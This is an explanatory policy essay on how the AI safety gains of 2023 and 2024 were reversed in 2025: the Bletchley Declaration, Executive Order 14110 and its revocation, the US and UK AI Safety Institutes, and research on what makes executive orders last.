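# How AI safety policies won through experts and executives were reversed, and whether public backing would have protected them

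## What AI safety advocates won in 2023 and 2024, and how

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it, for example to design a weapon, or because its makers lose control of it. It was mostly the concern of a small circle of researchers and funders until governments took it up in 2023 and 2024. Britain founded a public institute to test the most powerful AI models and hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union joined a declaration on the risks. In the United States, fifteen companies made safety promises to the White House, and President Joe Biden signed a long executive order, a written directive to federal agencies. Much of this was undone in early 2025. Donald Trump revoked the order, a new British government renamed the institute and narrowed its work, and the French hosts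 of that winter's summit in Paris gave priority to other subjects.

The people who won these policies had mostly played the inside game, using expertise and access to persuade officials, ministers and company leaders directly. In the outside game, campaigners organise voters, members and allied groups to press decision-makers. Charbel, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety and has played both, described the inside game in a 2026 essay. The adviser turns up, listens, finds out what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if it is outside the adviser's own topic. Weeks or months later, the official rings with a question about the adviser's topic. Charbel thinks the method suits ministries because perhaps three or four people there matter and they all know each other, so one pushy meeting can damage the adviser's standing with all of them.

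### Politicians who wanted AI explained

Few American legislators cared about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Jerry McNerney, who took over the House AI caucus in 2018, said in Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* (2023) that a typical meeting drew 18 or 20 of the chamber's 435 members. By the spring of 2023 members were crowding into briefings and admitting how little they knew. Ted Lieu, a congressman with a computer science degree, rated his own understanding at about five out of ten in Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023) quotes an invitation to one caucus briefing citing "a clear lack of understanding" of what AI is. In June the Senate held its first briefing for all senators devoted only to AI. Majority Leader Schumer told the chamber that day, in his speech *Artificial Intelligence*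 (2023), that elected representatives could not afford to be in the dark about the technology. Some senators at the briefing asked how AI learns and where its data comes from.

Congress had little technical expertise of its own. It had defunded its technology assessment office in the 1990s, and its pay caps made it hard to keep technical staff, who could earn far more in Silicon Valley. Lawmakers therefore relied on outsiders to explain AI. Schumer's office met close to 100 of them, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hosted a private dinner where he had ChatGPT write lawmakers a speech. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained to Gulf News that such dinners had made Altman's Senate hearing chummy.

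In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht says safety advocates offered politicians a package deal, in which a leading expert gave them a clear account of AI along with a warning. He argues that this worked because good explanations were scarce and politicians in 2023 knew they needed one. Neither reason depended much on whether voters cared.

In autumn 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid them through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Schumer's three closest allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.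 That spring the foundation also gave more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity research to RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, said he had shared a plan to license advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and he asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet.

Critics objected to both the network's policies and its low profile. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial ties to Moskovitz or the foundation. Horizon's director replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had such reach because Washington had too few staff who understood the technology. Congress never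 passed a licensing law. The network's low profile also meant that few outsiders watched these policies take shape, so few had a reason to defend them later.

### Downing Street and Bletchley

Before ChatGPT, the British government left AI to existing regulators and avoided rules on the technology itself. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a research paper on British AI policy, ChatGPT's release strengthened fears that this was not enough. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then took a personal interest, and Leicht traces the British gains to his repeated encounters with prominent safety advocates.

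On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the fullest account of the meeting, reports that after some polite talk about economic opportunity, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He got each of them to agree to pre-release review, meaning that the government could examine a powerful model before the public could use it. A month-old taskforce of officials, with an initial £100 million, would do the testing. The joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed, a phrase that hardly any government had previously used in an official paper about AI.

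Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access" to models, before his staff knew what that access would include. The government asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and an AI company's most valuable asset. The companies refused to consider it. Officials dropped the request, privately conceded that they should never have made it, and settled for testing through a chat interface, with a promise from the companies not to log the tests. They had concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them, because the arrangement depended on their goodwill.

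The summit followed on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants, including China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It was remarkable that 28 countries endorsed this when many people still thought of the field as science fiction. But the governments only "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and no signatory took on an enforceable duty. A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, without China, then discussed testing and issued the statement in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Billy Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that Sunak gave few details when he announced early access for governments.

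Sunak also used the summit to turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch (Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1), and that its budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart. No other government had as advanced a testing capability.

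The UK AI Safety Institute had no legal power to make a company hand over anything. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. The most vocal supporters at its launch were companies it would be testing. The announcement carries praise from the heads or senior executives of Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

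### Pledges and an order in Washington

The American sequence looks much the same. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in June Biden met AI experts in San Francisco. On 21 July seven companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the commitments and lists the meetings that led up to them. Eight more companies signed on in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.

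The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, to guard unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what new models could and could not safely do. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The promises were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The administration said they were a first step and that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement.

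Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. Among other things, it created a transparency regime for the most powerful models, and its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control by deception, an idea central to the safety literature. How far outsiders shaped the text is in dispute. A hostile letter to RAND's chief executive, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) put on its website, alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in the drafting, above all in the section on safety and security. The letter also gives RAND's much narrower account, that it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. Even by that account, RAND contributed to a presidential order within months of receiving a large grant for AI risk research.

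The gains continued in 2024. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to models before deployment. By the UK AI Security Institute's count, ten such institutes belonged to an international network by late that year.

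### What each gain was in law

These British, American and summit gains took four forms, and in each case one office-holder or company could withdraw without anyone else's consent. None was a statute (a law passed by a legislature), which normally takes another law to repeal.

| Gain | Date | Legal form | Who could undo it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for British testers | June 2023 | Voluntary pledge | Each company, for its own models |
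| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | Voluntary pledge | Each company, for itself |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Order | Any later president, by signature |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Summit declaration | Each signatory, for itself; the host of each later summit chose its agenda |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Administrative body | The British government of the day |
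| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Administrative body | The US commerce secretary |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary pledge | Each company, for itself |

The pledges had some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against an American company for deceiving its customers if it breaks a public promise. But nothing stopped a company from openly dropping the promise. Section 13(c) of the executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), rules out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government. So a campaign group could not sue to keep the order in effect, and by 31 January 2025 the Federal Register (2025) was referring to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

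The European Union passed a statute, the AI Act, in 2024. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates inside regulatory bodies with championing its testing and transparency requirements, but also reports that by late 2025 the EU was set to weaken and delay it. A statute makes a reversal harder, though sometimes by less than its authors hope. In London and Washington, the politicians involved had said legislation was the next step. Labour won the 2024 British election after promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but by January 2025 no bill had reached Parliament.

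### A majority and a constituency

The gains also had little organised membership behind them. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July 2023, and the executive order has passages on workers and on discrimination that such groups could claim as their own. But those named in accounts of how model testing and the British institute came about are company heads, researchers, officials and a foundation. No union or association had built its membership around either one. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, did hold protests, but the head of its American branch admitted that they were often very small.

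The advocates lacked a public constituency, meaning people organised around a policy who notice a threat to it and can punish a politician for reversing it. Majority approval in a poll doesn't provide this. Suppose a town of 20,000 subsidises a late-night bus, and a poll finds that 70 per cent want to keep it. If the council quietly drops the bus from next year's budget, most of those 14,000 people will never hear about it, and the rest will go on voting about schools and parking. But suppose 300 hospital cleaners ride that bus home, and someone at their union reads the council's agenda. The cleaners fill the public gallery, and the councillor for their ward, who won by 120 votes, starts looking for money to keep the bus. The cleaners are a constituency, and they would be one even if only 40 per cent of the town had wanted to keep the bus.

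The cleaners differ from the other supporters partly in organisation and partly in salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote, donate or contact a representative. Leicht points out that AI safety has plenty of stated support but little salience, since people tell pollsters that they favour safety rules, then leave the subject out when listing what matters to them. Charbel still prefers the inside game, but concedes that access to ministers depends on who is in office and will probably vanish on election day. Sunak lost his election in July 2024, and Biden's party lost the White House that November.

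If advocates had built organised public support in 2023, would it have stopped the later reversals? Or were these policies so easy to undo, and the new governments so set on undoing them, that organised supporters could only have made the reversals politically harder?

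## The revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110 was the only gain of 2023 and 2024 that put a compulsory duty on AI companies. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, assigned work to federal agencies. The duty on companies took up a few paragraphs of section 4.2.

### Reports, thresholds and tasks

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons or automating cyberattacks. Models met this definition even if their developers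 had added safeguards.

Such a company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, how it protected that work from attack, and who held the model's weights. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for technical standards, was to write guidance for these tests. Until NIST published it, companies had to report what their own tests had found about a few named dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

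Officials cannot know how dangerous an unfinished model will turn out to be, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. It required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. It also required reports on computing clusters that were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The commerce secretary could revise all these numbers.

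The government demanded the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce officials therefore argued, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would soon build these models into their products, and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable. Some Republicans in Congress called this a misuse of the law, according to Robusto's explainer for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. The reporting requirement did not let officials delay or forbid a model.

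The rest of section 4 set deadlines and duties for agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on testing and secure development. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for checking whether models could add to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, had to assess the risks of using AI in it every year. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

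### How much was ever in force

On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results".

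In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the survey routine. Each quarter, companies would email notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Public comment closed on 11 October, but Biden's officials never issued the final rule, and they left the rule for cloud companies unfinished too. Accounts of January 2025 therefore seem to disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press story, describes the reporting requirement as in effect until the day of the repeal, whereas Robusto calls the rule's requirements "theoretical". Companies had been ordered to report through the survey, but the quarterly system was still only a proposal.

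The duty also reached very few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that 10²⁶ operations was more than all, or virtually all, of the models then in use had needed. It estimated that the quarterly system would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That figure is hard to reconcile with Trump's complaint of "onerous and unnecessary government control", quoted in Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025).

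Some opponents objected instead to secrecy. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025) that closed-door access let officials press developers into "fixes" before a release. Companies filed their reports in confidence, and the public learned almost nothing about what happened to the reports, so outsiders could not confirm Cochrane's suspicion or point to a danger the reports had caught.

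### Thirteen months' notice, then one signature

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform made the same pledge in July 2024, calling the order "dangerous" and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that Biden had invited the backlash by trying to make AI law by decree. The pledge carried little electoral risk. The Associated Press observed that month, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that AI had become a popular topic of conversation but not yet a top concern for voters.

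On 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration, Trump signed Order 14148, which revoked 78 presidential actions, according to the list in the Federal Register. Newspapers and law firms gave lower totals, but Trump also used 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI, is item (ggg), between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

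When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he left in place two AI-related orders from Biden's last weeks, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Reporters asked Trump about the data centre order the next day. He seemed not to know it, but said it sounded like something he would like.

Guidelines issued under an executive order stay published after it is revoked, and memoranda issued under it still bind agencies. Trump signed Order 14179, which addressed these earlier actions, on 23 January. As published in the Federal Register, it directed his science adviser, his national security adviser and his new adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, the investor David Sacks, to review "immediately" everything that agencies had done under the old order and identify whatever stood in the way of American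 "global AI dominance". Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, officials were to grant companies and others every available exemption.

Order 14179 also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Some accounts wrongly date the revocation of Biden's order to the signing of Order 14179. Trump had already frozen unfinished regulations across the government on his first day, and agencies had already paused their work on Biden's AI policies, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*.

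### What ended and what survived

| Work linked to Order 14110 | Its standing on 20 January 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | One mandatory survey, in 2024 | Ended |
| Commerce rule for quarterly reports | Proposed | Frozen before it took effect |
| Commerce rule for cloud companies | Proposed | Frozen before it took effect |
| Budget office memoranda on government use and purchase of AI | In force | Replaced in April 2025 |
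| NIST guidance on generative AI | Published | Survived |
| NIST's work on AI standards | Required by two statutes | Continued, with new priorities |
| US AI Safety Institute | Set up under Commerce's existing powers | Became CAISI in June 2025 |

The budget office memoranda had probably affected more people than the reporting duty. Under the first, a federal agency had to stop using an AI tool unless it could show that the tool was not harming the public. The second applied similar conditions to the AI that agencies bought. These were the parts of Biden's policy that dealt with biased medical software and with face recognition that had led to wrongful arrests, and they were also the closest to what Trump's allies meant by ideology. The budget office replaced them in April 2025 with two new memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22.

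NIST's standards work survived because Congress had ordered much of it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 direct the agency to develop a framework for managing AI risk and to support technical standards for trustworthy systems. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists both laws and marks Order 14110 as rescinded. It also lists Trump's AI orders from 2019 and 2020 and his action plan of July 2025. The plan gave NIST many new tasks, including researching how to control and interpret models and evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced ones.

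### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, using powers it already had, as Robusto explains, and announced it a day or so after Biden signed the order. Section 4.1 of the order gives its testing tasks to NIST and does not mention an institute, though several news reports at the time described the institute as a creation of the order. The institute therefore survived the revocation, but without the instructions that had been its main justification.

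The AI Safety Institute's legal position was weak. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described it as established "on a temporary basis". Members of both parties had sponsored bills to establish it in law, but Congress had not passed any. The institute had about 30 employees when Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) described its future as in doubt. A month later, news broke of planned layoffs at NIST, and Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, judged the institute "effectively done for".

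That judgement was premature. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he kept the centre inside NIST, along with its main activity, testing AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The centre also remained the industry's main point of contact in the government, a role Biden had given the institute in October 2024.

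Lutnick narrowed the tests to "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. His examples left out models that escape human control by deception, which had been part of Biden's definition of danger. Lutnick also told CAISI to look for back doors in foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The old institute's supporters had not asked for either task. A year later NIST renamed the institute's consortium, which had started with about 200 industry partners, and shifted its focus towards innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

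Safety advocates reacted calmly to the name change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published the response of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission.

The institute had organised defenders, though hardly any were voters. More than 45 companies, universities and nonprofits, among them Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had joined a campaign for a law authorising it. Mike Rounds, the Republican co-leader of the Senate AI Caucus, praised NIST's services in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. At Lutnick's confirmation hearing in January 2025, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, suggested that both parties could agree on the institute's work "if you think of it as standards", and Lutnick went along with that. Just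 over four months later, the institute had a new name that included the word "standards". The companies' support may have saved the institute, or Lutnick may simply have wanted a body that could test Chinese models, and his announcement is consistent with either explanation.

### Who objected

Most objections to the repeal came from policy organisations in Washington. Alondra Nelson called it a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". She had led the White House science office under Biden and was now at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns against the big technology companies, said that protections against AI fraud and housing discrimination had disappeared with the order. The privacy group EPIC condemned the repeal on 31 January, eleven days after it took place.

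Groups closer to the safety advocates reacted more mildly. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order* (MacKenzie) that developers no longer had to share their safety tests, but stressed the "strong foundation" Trump still had to build on.

Democrats in Congress are almost absent from the coverage. Roll Call, which mainly covers Congress, quoted lawyers, a think tank and Accountable Tech on the new policy, but no member of either chamber. The Associated Press stories of that week and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted none either. This evidence is imperfect, because a senator's press release can easily go unreported. Still, Schatz's remark at the hearing was about saving the institute, and he made it in a tone of compromise. The strongest reactions from elected Democrats came from California. Scott Wiener, a state senator,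 told Politico that protecting the public would now have to happen "at the state level". Jerry McNerney, a fellow state senator who had once led the House AI caucus, was also wary of the new administration's approach.

Congressional Democrats responded much more loudly when Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) named ten senators who had joined Edward Markey's bill to block it, while Schatz worked on a separate attempt. In January 2025, the AI order had to compete for attention with the 77 other items on Trump's list. One of those had strengthened Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and another aimed to lower the price of prescription drugs. Trump revoked both at the same time as the AI order, although their subjects have far larger and better organised followings than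 AI safety.

The executives whose cooperation had made the gains of 2023 possible did not defend the order either. Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale, said he strongly agreed with parts of it and would not name a part that had done harm, but he still welcomed the new administration. On 20 January Trump removed the duty on companies like Altman's to report their safety tests. The next day Altman stood beside him to launch Stargate, a $500 billion data centre venture, and told him, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you".

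### How much was lost

People with different interests agreed that the repeal changed little at first. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology and had supported the order, said its work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. Agencies had written their reports, and anyone could still use them. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the repeal partly symbolic for the same reason, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* found that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact."

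These verdicts suit the agencies' tasks, which had deadlines and were mostly done. They fit the reporting duty less well, because Biden's officials had designed it for models that did not yet exist. The officials set the threshold above nearly everything on the market and expected more companies to cross it as the technology advanced. Under the order, a company that trained its first model above 10²⁶ operations in the summer of 2025 would have had to report its safety tests to the government, but after the revocation on 20 January it had no such duty unless it had signed a voluntary agreement.

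The legal power behind the reporting duty still existed. Congress had not changed the Defense Production Act, and Trump had not revoked Executive Order 13603, the earlier order that let Commerce run surveys under the act. A president could have told the department to send another survey the next day. But officials no longer had a standing instruction to do so, and they had never finished the rule that would have made the surveys routine.

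That rule was the one place where organised supporters might have changed the outcome. Commerce had 101 days to finish it between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration. Removing a final rule normally takes a new rulemaking or a vote in Congress, so Trump could not have ended it with item (ggg). Supporters had also known since December 2023 that a repeal was coming. Yet nobody outside the government had much reason to press for the rule, since the reports were secret and the people they might protect would never have known of them. The new Republican majorities could also have struck down a rule issued that late by a simple vote in each chamber. Commerce never finished the rule, so Trump did not need Congress to act. The Brennan Center notes that his own June 2026 scheme for testing models before release was voluntary.

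## What makes executive orders last

Every modern president has had the power to revoke earlier orders, as Trump did with Order 14110, yet most executive orders outlast the presidency that produced them. Political scientists have studied which orders survive and why, and their work helps to show whether the AI order was revoked for lack of public support or would have been revoked anyway.

### How often presidents undo orders

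Sharece Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, has done much of this research. In *Between Two Fires* (2023), she reports that presidents later changed half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They amended 21 per cent, revoked 31 per cent and replaced 9 per cent with newer orders. These figures add up to more than half because some orders were changed in more than one way.

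Kenneth Lowande and Michael Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts* (2024), examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked about 75 per cent of them. This mostly agrees with Thrower's results. Thrower's figure of one half includes amendments, which leave an order in force, and her revocation rate of 31 per cent means that 69 per cent were not revoked. The remaining gap of about six points probably comes from the choice of years. Starting in 1937 adds some 1,900 orders by Franklin Roosevelt. Most orders at that time dealt with particular assets or people, such as a tract of public land, and later presidents had little reason to revisit them.

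Many revocations also just cleared out old orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. They made up about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Lowande and Poznansky therefore looked only at the presidential term after the one in which an order was signed, to find out how the next president treats it. On average, 11 per cent of orders were revoked in that term.

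Simple percentages have another weakness, because they treat old and new orders alike. By 2013, presidents had had 63 years to revoke an order from 1950 but only one year to revoke an order from 2012. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this problem. Researchers follow each order year by year and measure the hazard, which is the share of orders in force at the start of a year that the president revokes during it. An order still in force when the study ends counts as having lasted at least that long. Researchers then test which conditions raise or lower the hazard. Small differences add up over time. If presidents revoke 1 per cent of surviving orders each year, about 82 out of 100 remain after twenty years, but at 3 per cent a year only about 54 do.

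### Congress and the president's popularity

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study how an order's original features and the later political climate affected revocations between 1937 and 2013. Orders lasted longer if the president who signed them had faced a Congress controlled by the other party, if they rested on a recent law, or if they concerned foreign policy. They were most likely to be revoked when a president with very different politics took office. Thrower explains the first result by arguing that a president who expects trouble from Congress writes a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she adds that orders written under an opposing Congress are also better made.

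Lowande and Poznansky checked this study and found errors in the data, including 65 orders listed with the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors changed little. But by changing which other factors they included in the analysis, they could make nearly every main effect positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. That presidents revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with was the most robust finding, and the least surprising.

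In *Between Two Fires*, Thrower instead estimated the separate chances that a president would amend or revoke an order in each year of its life, because a president can amend an order several times but revoke it only once. Her data covered 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, excluding ceremonial ones such as those creating flags and medals. She expected Congress and the public to hold presidents back. Congress can punish a president by passing laws, withholding money, holding hearings or blocking nominations. The public can punish a president at the polls, and low ratings also make it harder to get bills through Congress.

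The odds that a president would revoke an order in a given year were 86 per cent lower when the other party controlled Congress, and 83 per cent lower when 46 per cent of Americans disapproved of the president than when 28 per cent did. Neither condition had a clear effect on amendments, which usually change less than revocations and attract less attention.

Public opinion and Congress each constrained presidents more when the other was weak. Thrower measured how divided Congress was, since a deeply divided Congress cannot easily retaliate. Unpopular presidents revoked far fewer orders than popular ones when Congress was too divided to act, but popularity made no difference when Congress was united enough to act. Congress restrained popular presidents but had no measurable effect on the most unpopular ones, probably because they were already being careful.

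Thrower measured public opinion by the share of people who told Gallup that they disapproved of the president's overall performance. Her result therefore concerns the popularity of the president who might revoke an order, and it cannot show whether people liked the order. Her closest measure of public concern about an order's subject, the share of people who named it the country's most important problem, had no significant effect on revocations. Presidents revoked more orders in fields with more interest groups, but her count does not separate an order's defenders from its opponents.

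It is also uncertain whether voters punish presidents for acting alone. Some earlier studies found that they do, but *Public responses to unilateral policymaking*, which surveyed the same people more than once, found no evidence of this and some evidence that people approve of it. It also found that people may punish a president who fails to deliver the promised change, but most people probably know too little about what presidents do for this to work as a check.

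### Outcomes that no successor can undo

Lowande and Poznansky think researchers have paid too little attention to what an order does. Some orders set rules for officials' future conduct, and a new president can end these by telling officials to stop following them. Others are used to sell land, move an embassy or release secret documents, and revoking them does not return the land or make the documents secret again. A successor gains little except publicity from revoking this second kind of order.

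The two researchers sorted executive orders by whether the orders released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff. About 41 per cent of them did, and presidents revoked 21 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the rest. After allowing for political conditions, orders that did so were still 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next presidential term. The sorting was rough because a computer classified 63 per cent of the orders from phrases in their titles, but when the researchers classified a sample by hand, they agreed in 89 per cent of cases.

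One of their examples is the surplus military equipment that the federal government gives to local police. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered police forces to return tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets. Trump revoked the order two years later, but police did not get the equipment back. The army had scrapped most of it, which it had no use for, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up the old vehicles for target practice.

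Presidents now issue fewer orders of this kind, which made up most executive orders until the early 1950s but only about one in five since Reagan. Modern orders more often start a policy process or change rules inside the government. Lowande and Poznansky classify task forces and advisory commissions as easy to reverse.

### Orders that strengthen their supporters

A third account puts the most weight on organised supporters. In *Persistent unilateral action* (2024), David Foster argues that orders are fragile partly because, as is commonly believed, the law makes them easy to revoke, but also because of who seeks them. A group with enough influence gets Congress to pass a law, while a weaker group has to settle for an order from a friendly president. When a hostile president arrives, the weaker group is often still too weak to defend the order.

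Foster turns this into a mathematical model with two rounds. In the first, the president sympathises with the group but Congress does not. In the second, both are hostile. Policy is a point on a line, with the existing policy at 0 and the group's goals on the negative side. The group and its opponents spend resources to pull politicians towards their own positions. A law can move policy any distance, but an executive order can move it only as far as existing law allows.

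The resources of each side in a round are

B = α + β × F,

where α is the side's initial strength, F is how far the previous round's policy went in its favour (negative if it went against it), and β is how strongly such a gain or loss changes its resources. This last number stands for policy feedback, the effect of a policy, once in force, on who defends or attacks it later.

In Foster's numerical example, Congress prefers policy at 1, an order can move policy no further than −0.5, and opponents have a strength of 2. Supporters need a strength above 3.5 to get a law. If they have only 2, they get an order that moves policy to −0.5. In the second round, the hostile government sets policy at 1 − β, where β is the strength of feedback. With no feedback, policy goes to 1, which leaves supporters worse off than before the order. If β is 2, policy goes to −1, so the hostile government extends the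 policy it inherited. The order survives only if β is greater than 1.5.

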